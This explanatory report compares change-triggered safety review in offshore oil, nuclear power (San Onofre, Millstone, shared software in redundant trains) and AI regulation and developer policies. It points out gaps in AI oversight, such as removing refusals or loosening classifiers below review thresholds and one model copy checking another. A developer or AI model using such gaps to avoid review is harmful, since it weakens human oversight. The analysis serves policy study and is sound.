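| The technical knowledge behind the case has become outdated | Leaks prove more frequent across the industry than the case assumed |
| It proposes a modification or decommissioning that the case does not adequately address | Modifying the process plant to increase production |
| A series of proposed modifications would significantly change the overall risk of major accidents | A register of small changes shows that the facility no longer matches its description |
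| It proposes a significant change to the safety management system | A reorganisation that may affect safety-critical controls |
| A pipeline carries a mixture that the case did not contemplate | A new composition of petroleum or greenhouse gases |
| Activities differ from those in the case | Starting operation when the case covers only construction and installation |
| The facility loses a control that the case identifies as critical to safety | Permanently disabling an unreliable isolation valve on the seabed |
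| The risk to people has increased significantly, in one step or through a series of increases | An infestation by a disease-carrying pest |

In two of these examples, the operator has to revise its case even though nobody has modified anything. Leaks turn out to be more common than engineers thought, or a pest arrives, and the argument no longer fits the facts. The American reactor rule applies only once a licensee proposes a change, so other rules have to cover new knowledge. This difference matters for AI models because outsiders often discover new ways around a model's safeguards while the model stays the same.

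Section 2.30 has two clauses on series of small changes. One applies to modifications that the operator is still proposing, if there are reasonable grounds to believe that together they would significantly change the overall risk of major accidents. The other applies to increases in risk that have already happened, and it covers any risk to the health or safety of people at or near the facility. An operator therefore can't defend a series of changes merely by showing that each was small. Neither clause gives a figure for "significant", but NOPSEMA suggests that a cumulative change is significant if it is likely to change the basis on which the regulator accepted the case. This is the British test applied to the combined effect of the changes.

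NOPSEMA also compares changes against a more stable baseline than HSE does. In Britain, the "current safety case" includes revisions the operator made without needing consent, so those revisions change the baseline. Australian operators may also amend their documents between formal revisions, but the safety case in force remains the version NOPSEMA accepted. Operators must submit a revised case for acceptance every five years, even if NOPSEMA has accepted smaller revisions in the meantime.

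Changes that match none of the triggers go through the operator's own "management of change" procedure. NOPSEMA's examples include turning a little-used storeroom into a gymnasium and replacing a fire-water pump with an identical one. The operator has to be sure that a replacement really is identical. NOPSEMA describes an accident in which workers had replaced the hydraulic motor of a crane's main hoist with one that looked very similar and fitted the same position but had very different torque. The new motor failed a week later while the crane was lowering a 50-tonne load, and part of the load struck and killed a crew member.

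The government's *Explanatory Statement, Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* (2024) warns operators not to use management of change as a substitute for formally revising the safety case when a change is long-term or significantly increases risk. Failing to submit a required revision is a strict liability offence, which means a prosecutor doesn't have to prove intent, so an operator that is unsure whether a change is "significant" has a strong reason to ask NOPSEMA. NOPSEMA normally has 30 days to decide on a revised safety case but can extend that time, and the old one stays in force until NOPSEMA accepts the revision.

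Norway requires consent for "major modifications" that a field's approved development plan does not cover. *§ 25 Consent requirements for certain activities*, from the offshore safety regulator Havtil, gives as examples a new module, major work on systems that contain hydrocarbons, and other major changes to physical barriers. Applications normally take nine weeks. Offshore Energy's *Major modifications at Norway’s offshore oil & gas field are a go* reports that Equinor obtained consent to connect a new field, Berling, to its Åsgard B platform. Ordinary projects can also need consent, and Havtil's *Consents* includes one for a hall to store scaffolding at a gas processing plant. Consent means less than acceptance of a British safety case. According to Havtil's *When do operators require consent?*, it means that Havtil is confident the company can carry out the activity prudently, not that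 Havtil has approved the facility, equipment or procedures. If the assumptions behind a consent change significantly, Havtil can require a new one.

### One compressor under two tests

Suppose the pressure in a gas field is falling, and the operator of a British platform wants to add a compressor to keep the gas flowing to shore. The compressor brings more gas onto the platform and adds joints that could leak. A blast wall protects the refuge where workers would shelter after an explosion. The platform and its figures are invented.

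| | Before | With the compressor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gas explosions per year | 0.00050 | 0.00053 |
| Explosion pressure on the blast wall | 0.60 bar | 0.63 bar |
| Pressure the wall can withstand | 1.00 bar | 1.00 bar |

Under HSE's test, the operator has to consider whether the argument HSE accepted still holds. More hydrocarbons and modified plant are both on HSE's list of examples, so the operator would probably treat the change as material and submit a revision three months ahead. HSE's specialists could then check whether the gas detectors and escape routes still suit a more crowded deck, and ask whether the operator could reasonably put the compressor further from the refuge.

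American reactor engineers would instead work through the eight criteria. To apply those criteria here, let explosion pressure stand in for radiation dose. Explosions become 6 per cent more frequent, which is within the 10 per cent that the nuclear industry's guidelines treat as minimal. The permitted increase in pressure is

0.10 × (1.00 − 0.60) = 0.04 bar,

and the actual increase is 0.03 bar. If the safety case already covers explosions in that part of the platform, the compressor creates no different type of accident. Provided that it also meets none of the remaining criteria, the operator could install and run it without consent. It would not have to show that it had chosen the safest reasonable position, because the criteria compare the new risk only with the old one.

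The nuclear test can also be stricter. Suppose an operator puts a large rack of equipment on an open deck. The rack contains no gas, but it obstructs the airflow, and the calculated explosion pressure on the wall rises from 0.20 to 0.40 bar. The nuclear allowance would be 0.08 bar, so the operator would need consent. Under the offshore test, the operator could argue that HSE accepted the safety case because the wall would survive the worst explosion, and the wall still would, by a wide margin. HSE could reply that doubling the pressure affects a major accident risk. Both sides could cite HSE's 2011 explanation in support, and the operator would not know whether the change was material until it asked HSE.

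### Predictability

With a list of criteria, an engineer knows which effects count and can often predict the result before contacting the regulator. The advantage is smaller than the compressor example suggests, because reactor engineers usually have to judge what is "minimal" without calculated figures, but they still know which considerations they can leave out. For example, changing maintenance contractors does not require consent under the eight criteria unless it affects something they cover, such as the likelihood that equipment will fail.

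A list of criteria covers only what its drafters thought of. None of the eight criteria concerns who runs the plant or how long it has been running, though both are on HSE's list of indirect changes. These omissions matter less at US reactors because separate rules govern licence transfers and renewals. A list of criteria for AI models would leave larger gaps unless legislators wrote similar rules too.

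An open-ended test adapts more easily to new technology. The British government has extended the 2015 regulations to carbon storage and offshore hydrogen without rewriting the test in regulation 24, whereas the NRC rewrote its criteria in 1999 and proposed changing them again in 2026. But that flexibility leaves operators less certain about which changes are material. OEUK, the industry body, acknowledges that deciding this can be challenging, and its guidance in effect adds a list to the test. The list consists of worked examples for production installations, each with a default answer on a five-point scale from "Yes" to "No", followed by factors that could change it.

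Operators can also use the safety case to make the test more predictable. NOPSEMA advises them to define in it which types of change they will handle alone and which will need a revision. Under HSE's inspectors' guide, a case may describe all the major modifications the operator already plans, with the dates they will come into use. Once the regulator has accepted such a case, the operator has a list specific to its installation, which it can revise as the installation changes.

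Judging whether a change is material depends on how specific the accepted safety argument is. If a safety case states that a particular wall will withstand a particular explosion, an engineer can check whether a new compressor makes that untrue. If an AI developer promises only "appropriate safeguards" in its safety framework, it could remove a classifier and still maintain that the basis for acceptance had not changed.

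## How nuclear operators have misjudged their own changes

Even with a list of criteria, the operator makes the first judgement. American licensees screen about 475 proposals per reactor each year and fully evaluate about five, according to *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), an inquiry by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General. The NRC checks only a small sample. Most of these changes cause no trouble, but the inquiry concerned one that did, the replacement of the steam generators at San Onofre in California.

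### San Onofre's new steam generators

In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water around them. The tube walls keep the radioactive water apart from the steam that drives the turbine, so a broken tube can let radioactivity out of the plant.

By the early 2000s, the four steam generators at San Onofre's Units 2 and 3 were wearing out. Southern California Edison, the plant's operator, ordered replacements from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in 2004 and expected the project to cost about $680 million. The new generators were as tall and wide as the old ones, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, weighed nearly 24 tons more, and had redesigned anti-vibration bars, which are meant to hold the tubes steady.

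Edison wanted to install the new generators without an amendment. Its specifications for the generators required the supplier to provide an engineering evaluation showing that 50.59 allowed this, as the environmental group Friends of the Earth later pointed out to the NRC. Edison did apply to amend the plant's technical specifications, and in June 2009 the NRC approved new criteria for inspecting and repairing the tubes and a new figure for peak pressure in the containment building after an accident. The NRC therefore approved limits that depended on the new generators without approving the generators' design.

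Edison's screening of the design found only three issues that needed full evaluation, all changes in methods of calculation. Edison marked the first seven criteria "N/A" and answered "no" to the eighth. It installed the Unit 2 generators between September 2009 and April 2010 and finished installing those for Unit 3 in February 2011.

On 31 January 2012 an alarm in the Unit 3 control room indicated that water was leaking from the reactor side of a steam generator. The leak was about 75 gallons a day, half the licence's limit for continued operation, but it was growing, and the operators shut the reactor down. Edison estimated that the radioactivity released gave a member of the public less than a millionth of the annual dose limit. The damage to the tubes was much more worrying. After less than a year of operation, more than 100 had been rubbing against their neighbours, and eight of the 129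 that Edison pressure-tested failed. Unit 2, which was already shut for refuelling, also had unexpected wear. Neither reactor ran again, and in June 2013 Edison announced that it would close both permanently.

*Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) attributes the wear to fluid-elastic instability, in which fast-flowing steam and water make tubes vibrate more and more strongly. The new bars did not hold the tubes firmly enough in the direction they vibrated. Mitsubishi had not expected this because its computer model, FIT-III, miscalculated the flow between the tubes. The generators were much closer to instability than the model indicated.

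### What the 2009 inspection missed

In August and September 2009, before the generators were installed, three NRC inspectors reviewed 35 items at San Onofre, including Edison's evaluation for Unit 2, and reported no significant findings. The inspector who reviewed that evaluation, an engineer, spent two or three days on it. He had joined the NRC straight from college, and this was about his second inspection of this kind. One of his two colleagues was still qualifying as an inspector.

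In October 2014 the NRC Office of the Inspector General called the inspection a missed opportunity. Its staff compared Edison's screening with the safety analysis report and found at least 14 changes in methods of evaluation that the screening did not list. Two NRC branch chiefs reviewed the package at the office's request and found further problems. Edison had made unsupported general claims, for instance that the new materials were a "vast improvement". It had also redone some analyses to show that the generators still met their requirements, and then treated the changes as having no adverse effect. Under the guidelines, a change that needs such a reanalysis counts as adverse and must go through full evaluation.

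NRC managers replied that the unlisted changes might legitimately not have needed a full evaluation. By 2014 nobody could tell, because Edison had not been required to document them. The Inspector General concluded only that there was no assurance the 2009 inspectors had been right to accept Edison's decision, not that Edison had needed a license amendment.

### Whether Edison needed an amendment

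Friends of the Earth petitioned the NRC in June 2012 to make Edison apply for a license amendment. Fairewinds, a consultancy whose analysis the group published, argued that Edison had avoided an amendment by presenting the new generators as "like-for-like". That part of the criticism was mistaken. NRC staff later confirmed that Edison had not treated the generators as identical replacements, which would have been exempt as maintenance, and had put them through screening and evaluation.

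There were two better arguments for an amendment, the first based on criterion (viii), which covers methods of evaluation. Edison had replaced one stress-analysis program, ANSYS, with another, ABAQUS, and justified the switch partly by showing that their results differed by no more than 1 per cent. That comparison would be relevant if Edison had altered one element of an existing method. After the leak, NRC inspectors decided that Edison had instead adopted a different method, which the NRC must already have approved for the "intended application". They nevertheless recorded only a minor violation, for inadequate documentation, reasoning that the NRC had approved ABAQUS at other plants in "similar applications". The Inspector General objected that the rule does not say "similar". The regional office then argued that the approval of ABAQUS at Comanche Peak, a plant in Texas, was similar enough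 to qualify.

The other argument came from a former deputy head of the NRC region that oversaw San Onofre. He thought the new generators met criterion (ii) because the flow conditions and weak tube support made a malfunction more than minimally more likely. But he was judging by what the NRC knew in 2013, and said he could not speak to what was known in 2009 or 2010. When Edison did its evaluation, its supplier's model showed adequate margin. His argument therefore holds only if the criterion applies to the true risk, which Edison did not know, or if Edison should have distrusted the model. On the second point, he said that Edison knew some of the flow calculations looked wrong and had used its engineering judgement to accept them.

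NRC staff disagreed. Dapas and colleagues found that Edison's decision not to seek an amendment was consistent with the rule. They also saw nothing wrong with designing a component so that it would not need one, since a change that stays within the criteria is safe enough without prior review. NRC answered the petition in October 2015 with its *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*. It agreed that Edison had not needed an amendment and dismissed the request to order one as moot because the plant had closed.

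These two documents are not independent. William Dean, the NRC's director of reactor regulation, signed both, and Marc Dapas headed the region whose inspection the Inspector General had criticised. The board that reviewed the petition considered the shortcomings the Inspector General had found, but decided it wasn't worth further work to establish conclusively whether any of them would have required an amendment. The staff's position is reasonable for the changes that inspectors examined, but the evidence doesn't settle whether it is right about the unlisted ones.

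### Whether a review would have caught the flaw

Even if Edison should have applied, the NRC might not have found the fault in the generators. The disputed programs calculated stresses, but the fault was in the model of how steam and water flowed. A member of the inspection team sent after the leak found that the safety analysis report did not describe the flow model used for the old generators. Edison therefore could not have "departed" from that model under criterion (viii), even though it was the calculation that mattered most.

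NRC officials interviewed by the Inspector General disagreed on both questions.

| Official | Did Edison need an amendment? | Would a review have caught the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Former deputy head of the region | Yes, in hindsight | Yes, the NRC would not have approved the design |
| Former head of the region | Thought the NRC should consider requiring one for some major components | It would not have validated the design, but reviewers would have asked good questions |
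| Deputy head of the region in 2014 | Not for the changes inspected; unknown for the rest | Doubtful, because reviewers may accept a model's output |
| Acting director of reactor regulation in 2014 | Could not say | No |

The former head of the region thought a review might have helped because Edison's design for San Onofre allowed steam to make up as much as 95 per cent of the volume of the steam-water mixture in parts of the generator. No other plant in the industry was above 90 per cent. A reviewer working through the NRC's standard criteria would have noticed the difference and asked for an explanation, even without knowing that FIT-III was wrong.

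According to the NRC's inspection report *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2013), Edison's staff repeatedly questioned the FIT-III model and its results during the design, but then accepted Mitsubishi's proposal. Mitsubishi's outside consultants also raised concerns about the model, but the company did not rigorously evaluate them. The NRC cited Edison for failing to verify the design, under a quality assurance rule that applies whether or not a change needs a license amendment.

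People with better access to the model than any regulator would get had repeatedly questioned it without finding the error, which weakens the case that a review would have caught the flaw. But a regulator can withhold consent until it gets a good answer, whereas Edison's engineers could only advise a company that had already committed to the project. A review would probably have raised the right question, but it is much less certain that the answer would have exposed the error.

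The NRC's former director of reactor regulation cautioned against drawing general conclusions from one failure. Of the 65 plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them under 50.59 since 1989, and he knew of no such problem at the others. A review of 12 years of inspections also produced 138 findings about the use of 50.59, none particularly significant for safety. This is good evidence that licensees rarely cause serious harm by misusing the rule, but weaker evidence that they apply it correctly, because inspectors look at so few of the changes.

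### Shared software in separate safety trains

San Onofre's safety analysis already included the possibility of a broken tube, but the engineers misjudged how likely it was. Digital controls, by contrast, could make equipment fail in combinations that the analysis had left out.

A reactor's safety systems usually come in two or more "trains", separate sets of equipment that can each do the whole job. Suppose that each of two trains fails on one demand in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both trains fail together on

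0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of demands, or one in ten thousand. Now suppose that an engineer replaces the old relays in both trains with controllers running the same program, and that on one demand in a thousand the program meets a condition that makes it stop. The condition reaches both controllers at once. The chance of losing both trains rises to about 0.0011, eleven times what it was, even if each controller is otherwise as reliable as the relays it replaced. The figures are invented, but they show why a second copy of a program gives little protection against a mistake in the program.

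Engineers found a fault of this kind at the Turkey Point plant in Florida in November 1994. The plant used programmable sequencers to connect emergency equipment to the power supply in the right order. During a test, one sequencer failed to respond to an emergency signal, and engineers traced the failure to an error in the software for the sequencers' self-tests. The other sequencers had the same error, so keeping the equipment physically separate had not protected the plant from it.

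Criterion (vi), the "different result" test, was hard to apply to upgrades that put the same software in redundant trains. Many of the original analyses assume that one train fails and another works, so they don't cover every result that can follow when a software fault disables both. Because engineers generally can't prove that a complex program contains no errors, a strict reading would send almost every such upgrade to the NRC. A looser reading would let licensees dismiss the possibility of a shared fault by asserting that they had written the software carefully.

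Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2002 left much room for the looser reading. By November 2013 the agency had sent the Nuclear Energy Institute a summary of its concerns about that guidance, an effort that Dapas and colleagues mention as separate from the work on San Onofre. Meanwhile, licensees were unsure which upgrades they could make without NRC approval, and some kept old analogue equipment that was getting hard to repair.

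In May 2018 the NRC clarified its position in Supplement 1 to Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22. A licensee may proceed without an amendment if it can show that the likelihood of a common software failure is "sufficiently low". This means much lower than that of the failures in the safety analysis report, and comparable to that of other common failures the report leaves out, such as maintenance errors. The licensee must support this with evidence about design features that prevent or limit such failures, the quality of the development process, and the equipment's operating record. The supplement was not aimed at wholesale replacement of the systems that shut down the reactor or start its emergency cooling, where a common failure would do the most damage.

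The institute then wrote Appendix D to its guidelines, NEI 96-07, and the NRC endorsed it in 2020 with some clarifications. Under Appendix D, a licensee that can't show a common failure is sufficiently unlikely works out its effect on the plant and compares that with the results in the safety analyses. If two cooling controllers fail together but the plant's response is no worse than in an accident already analysed, the result is not "different", even if the report doesn't mention that joint failure. If the response goes beyond the analysis, the licensee needs an amendment.

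The guidance made the criterion usable, but the first step still depends on a qualitative judgement, and the evidence is weakest for new software with little record in use. Before anyone has found a bug, a reviewer can at least check a diagram easily for one program or one shared data link in equipment that the safety analysis report treats as independent. A reviewer should be able to spot in the same way that an AI developer is using one copy of a model to check the work of another.

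### Millstone and the neglected baseline

The operator of the Millstone plant in Connecticut changed its refuelling practice without treating this as a change. During refuelling, workers move used fuel into a pool of water, which has to carry away the heat the fuel still gives off. The safety analysis for Millstone's Unit 1 assumed that a normal refuelling would put about a third of the reactor's fuel into the pool, and that moving all of it would be exceptional. For years the operator routinely moved all of it, sometimes sooner after shutdown than the analysis allowed.

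George Galatis, an engineer at the plant's operator, noticed the discrepancy in 1992. He spent much of the next three years trying to get his managers to resolve it, then petitioned the NRC in August 1995. The practice was not necessarily dangerous, and the NRC approved it in November through a licence amendment. But by then the agency had reason to doubt that the rest of the plant matched its documents. All three Millstone reactors were shut by the spring of 1996, and the NRC would not let them restart until the company showed that they conformed to their licences. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never restarted.

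In this case, anyone who compared the refuelling log with the assumptions in the safety analysis report could have seen that the exception had become routine. The eight criteria and their stricter predecessors would not have helped, because engineers apply them only to something they have recognised as a change.

Inspections in 1996 and 1997 found many discrepancies between plants' safety analysis reports and their actual design and operation. The Nuclear Energy Institute wrote guidelines for keeping the reports up to date, which the NRC endorsed in 1999, but the problem persisted. After the leak at San Onofre, NRC regional staff noticed that Edison's updated report omitted many changes the company had made to the old steam generators over 25 years. Edison had compared the new generators with these modified ones, which no longer matched what the NRC had originally reviewed.

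The NRC was poorly placed to notice. Edison had submitted six updates of its report over about ten years, but the NRC Office of the Inspector General found records of only two reviews. Of the most recent updates from 21 plants, NRC project managers had reviewed five within the 90 days allowed by internal guidance, and nine had waited more than a year. Two project managers said colleagues considered these reviews a low priority.

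Calculations can drift in the same way. While studying San Onofre, Dapas and colleagues found a potentially misleading sentence in the institute's guidelines. Edison had quoted it in its evaluation, but they did not think it had caused the errors there. The sentence could be read as letting a licensee compare a revised method with the previous revision, when the rule requires a comparison with the version in the safety analysis report. If ten successive revisions each lowered the calculated stress by 1 per cent, the total reduction would be nearly 10 per cent, yet each revision would look "essentially the same" as the one before.

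## Change triggers already in AI law and developers' policies

Edison and Millstone's operator at least knew which document to compare a change with and who could refuse it. Several AI laws and company policies also impose duties when an AI system changes, but they compare the change with different things: a product assessment, an amount of computing, a written argument about risk, or the developer's own best earlier model. Most require someone to assess or publish something, but very few let anyone outside the company refuse the change.

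### High-risk systems in the European Union

The strictest change rule in the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applications or forms part of a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements for things such as accuracy and human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a "substantial modification" as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

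According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a system changed in this way counts as new and should go through a new conformity assessment. Its examples of such changes are a new operating system and a new software architecture.

The rule applies to the whole system, so it can cover changes that involve no training. Suppose a software firm sells a tool that filters job applications and leaves every decision to a human recruiter. The firm then edits the system prompt to make the tool recommend rejections, and connects it to an email account so it can send them. The model's weights are unchanged, but the recruiter now has less control, which bears on the requirement for human oversight. The firm would probably have to reassess the system.

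For recruitment software and many other high-risk uses, the provider does its own assessment of the modified system. For many medical devices and some biometric systems, an independent certifier called a notified body must approve the modified system before it can go on sale. This approval is the closest thing in the Act to a reactor licence amendment, although the certifier is usually a private company that the provider pays.

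The Act's wording also leaves some room for dispute, because the recital refers to a change that "may affect" compliance, while the definition requires that compliance is in fact affected. Before 1999, American reactor licensees argued over similar words in their own rule, which covered any accident probability that "may be increased". A recital helps courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, so the definition's narrower test probably prevails. A provider could then conclude from its own analysis that compliance is unaffected and skip the assessment that would have checked that analysis. Edison did something similar at San Onofre when it redid its calculations and then treated the changes as having no adverse effect.

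These duties are not yet in force. A European Union regulation adopted in 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. It also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which is one basis for classifying a system as high-risk, to components that could harm people's health and safety or property. Businesses are still working out how the test applies to agents. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study by a Brussels think tank, includes a separate case on adding agentic capabilities to a general-purpose system used in a high-risk field.

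### The one-third rule

The Act places separate duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines on when a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's model also becomes a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

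The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and puts extra duties on its provider, once training has used more than 10^25 of these operations. For an original model of that size, the threshold is

10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

A company that fine-tunes the model with 10^22 operations uses 0.1 per cent of the original compute. It would need more than 300 such runs to reach the threshold.

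Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the guidelines include a fallback. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a modifier that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a threshold of one third of 10^25 operations if the model poses systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 if it doesn't. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists these figures as if they were the ordinary thresholds, but the Commission's wording supports Freshfields. The difference matters for larger models. If the original model took 10^26 operations, a company that knows this can use up to 3.3 × 10^25 before it becomes a provider, ten times the fallback threshold.

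A company that crosses the threshold must write technical documentation, summarise its training data and adopt a copyright policy, but only for the compute and data it added. If the original model poses systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. It does not have to wait for the Commission's consent.

The one-third rule also does not apply to the company that built the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that, under the guidelines, anything the original provider does to a model after its large pre-training run, including fine-tuning after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. OpenAI could therefore spend more than a third of the original compute on improving a released model, and it would legally still be the same model. OpenAI's duties as provider would still cover its updates, but the one-third rule only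 determines who is responsible for a modified model and was never meant to determine which updates a regulator should see beforehand.

The compute allowance for further training is a fraction of the compute the original developer used, so it grows with the model, whereas the nuclear allowance for radiation doses shrinks as a plant approaches its limit. Companies that modify the largest models, which tend to be the most capable, may therefore do the most further training before any duty applies.

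The fraction also doesn't account for accumulated changes. Suppose five companies fine-tune a 10^25-operation model in turn, each starting from the previous version and using 2 × 10^24 operations. Together they have doubled the total training compute, but none has crossed the threshold.

### Why the Commission counted compute

According to Freshfields, the underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a proxy for such a change. In an earlier draft of the guidelines, quoted by PYMNTS, the Commission called the point at which a modifier becomes a provider "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications", since many organisations fine-tune models built by others.

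A compute threshold has practical advantages. A company can usually estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, but it can measure the resulting capabilities only afterwards, with tests that experts may dispute. A small firm can show that it is exempt without running dangerous-capability tests. A Commission spokesperson made a similar case for the related compute test of whether a model is general-purpose, saying that companies should find it fairly easy to assess (The Stack, *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not*). The Commission also deliberately set the threshold high so that most businesses that adapt a model would stay below it.

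The drawback of using compute is that it measures the amount of training rather than its effect. A company could weaken a model's refusals with little compute and stay far below the one-third threshold. Another company could spend 4 × 10^24 operations teaching the model the legal terminology of several small languages and become a provider without making anything more dangerous. A training-compute rule also doesn't count a new system prompt, a new tool, better scaffolding or more time to reason, because none of these involves training the model.

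That last gap has widened since legislators began writing compute thresholds into law. OpenAI writes in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning have made improvements to its models more frequent, "sometimes without major new training runs". OpenAI concluded that it needed automated tests it could run more often. A lawmaker could as easily conclude that training compute is a reasonable way to choose which developers to regulate, but a poor guide to which of their updates to examine.

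### Model reports under the EU's Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the trigger more relevant to the original providers of systemic-risk models. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Each signatory gives the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, a model report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable.

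The signatory has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The chapter's examples include further post-training (training after the main run, such as fine-tuning), access to additional tools, and more inference-time compute. They also include serious incidents and new findings that cast doubt on earlier tests, so the trigger can apply even when the model has not changed, as it can for Australian offshore operators. The developer must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before a deliberate change reaches the market. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as for a model that has not changed.

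This is close to HSE's test for a material change, except that the developer only has to send the AI Office the updated report and can go ahead without the Office accepting it. The Commission can later order the developer to restrict the model or take it off the market, which gives the developer a reason to be careful.

### California and New York

California's frontier AI act, SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," the release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, according to ZwillGen. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments.

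SB 53 leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. British nuclear licensees also classify their own changes, but ONR can require its approval of their arrangements for doing so. California cannot require approval of a developer's definition. It can seek civil penalties if a developer breaks its own framework, which gives developers some incentive to define the term loosely.

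The phrase refers to a modified model, so it fits a change to the weights much better than a new prompt or tool. The provision also applies only when the developer makes the model available to others, so a developer that uses an improved model only internally has nothing to publish under it. A large developer must still assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

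Updates can also bring a model within the law for the first time, because the 10^26-operation threshold includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original training run. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, but another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would put it above. New York's RAISE Act counts a developer's later fine-tuning in the same way and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

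### Anthropic's comparison with its own earlier models

Developers' own policies are closer to the nuclear and offshore rules in one respect, because they state what the company will do before or after a particular kind of change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) relies mainly on a schedule, under which the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the threats considered, the evidence about its models, the safeguards in place and the company's judgement of the remaining risk. The report includes every publicly deployed model, and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports.

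Between Risk Reports, two events oblige Anthropic to publish an analysis of an individual model:

- It publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automated research that significantly exceed those of all models it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

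The baseline is therefore the strongest model that Anthropic has publicly analysed. This is sensible for finding new dangers at the frontier, and it catches a run of small improvements, provided that the company compares each new version with the last analysed model rather than the previous version. But it does not catch a change that makes a weak model much stronger but still weaker than the best one, even if the weak model has fewer safeguards.

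The trigger for public models depends on capability alone. If Anthropic loosened a classifier on a model it had already released, the model would be no more capable than before, and the company would not have to produce an off-cycle analysis. Such changes fall under a separate commitment, in which Anthropic says it will either keep to the safeguards described in a Risk Report or track and report noteworthy departures from them, generally in the next report. It also says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. American reactor licensees also report changes afterwards, but they have already evaluated those changes against the eight criteria.

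Approval stays inside Anthropic. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether deployment plans can proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But both must approve the report if Anthropic's case depends largely on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers are already creating. Outside review is required if the Trust requests it. It is also required when a report covers a model capable enough to automate AI research, as the policy defines it, and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. In either case, the reviewers comment on the report, but their approval is not required.

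### OpenAI's test for new and updated deployments

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with changes more directly. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. There are two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its examples of covered deployments are:

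- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- an agentic system that substantially advances what such systems can do, including an important one used only inside the company
- a significant change in the conditions under which an existing model is deployed, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if it means that the existing reports no longer reasonably apply
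- an incremental update or a distilled model with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability

The example about deployment conditions closely resembles the offshore test. It depends on whether the earlier argument still fits, and it can apply even if the model's weights are unchanged. It would cover many changes that a compute threshold misses.

The last example is harder to apply, because a developer has to test an update to know that it has produced an unexpected jump in capability, and the trigger is supposed to prompt that testing. Under OpenAI's footnote, a model that the company distils, fine-tunes or quantises (stores with less precise numbers to save computing) from one below the High threshold is presumed to need no further safety measures ordinarily, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Like the NRC's screening rule, this one depends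 on what the engineers count as a reason for doubt. The footnote's presumption doesn't apply to models derived from one that has already reached High.

A covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can determine whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study. The group also decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases. A model that crosses the High threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one that crosses the Critical threshold also needs them during development. The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

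OpenAI also tries to test for some changes in advance. It runs its dangerous-capability tests at the most capable settings, with the best scaffolding available at the time and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Those tests then cover a later deployment with weaker scaffolding or less computing per answer, much as a reactor's safety analysis can cover a later modification. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model could do, because scaffolding keeps improving, and says that it will reassess its tests as techniques develop. It does not say how large an improvement would require a retest.

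OpenAI may lower its own requirements in a field if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level in that field without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announce the adjustment, and remain more protective than the other developer. The nuclear and offshore rules have no equivalent provision that would let a reactor licensee, for example, relax its limits because another plant's are weaker.

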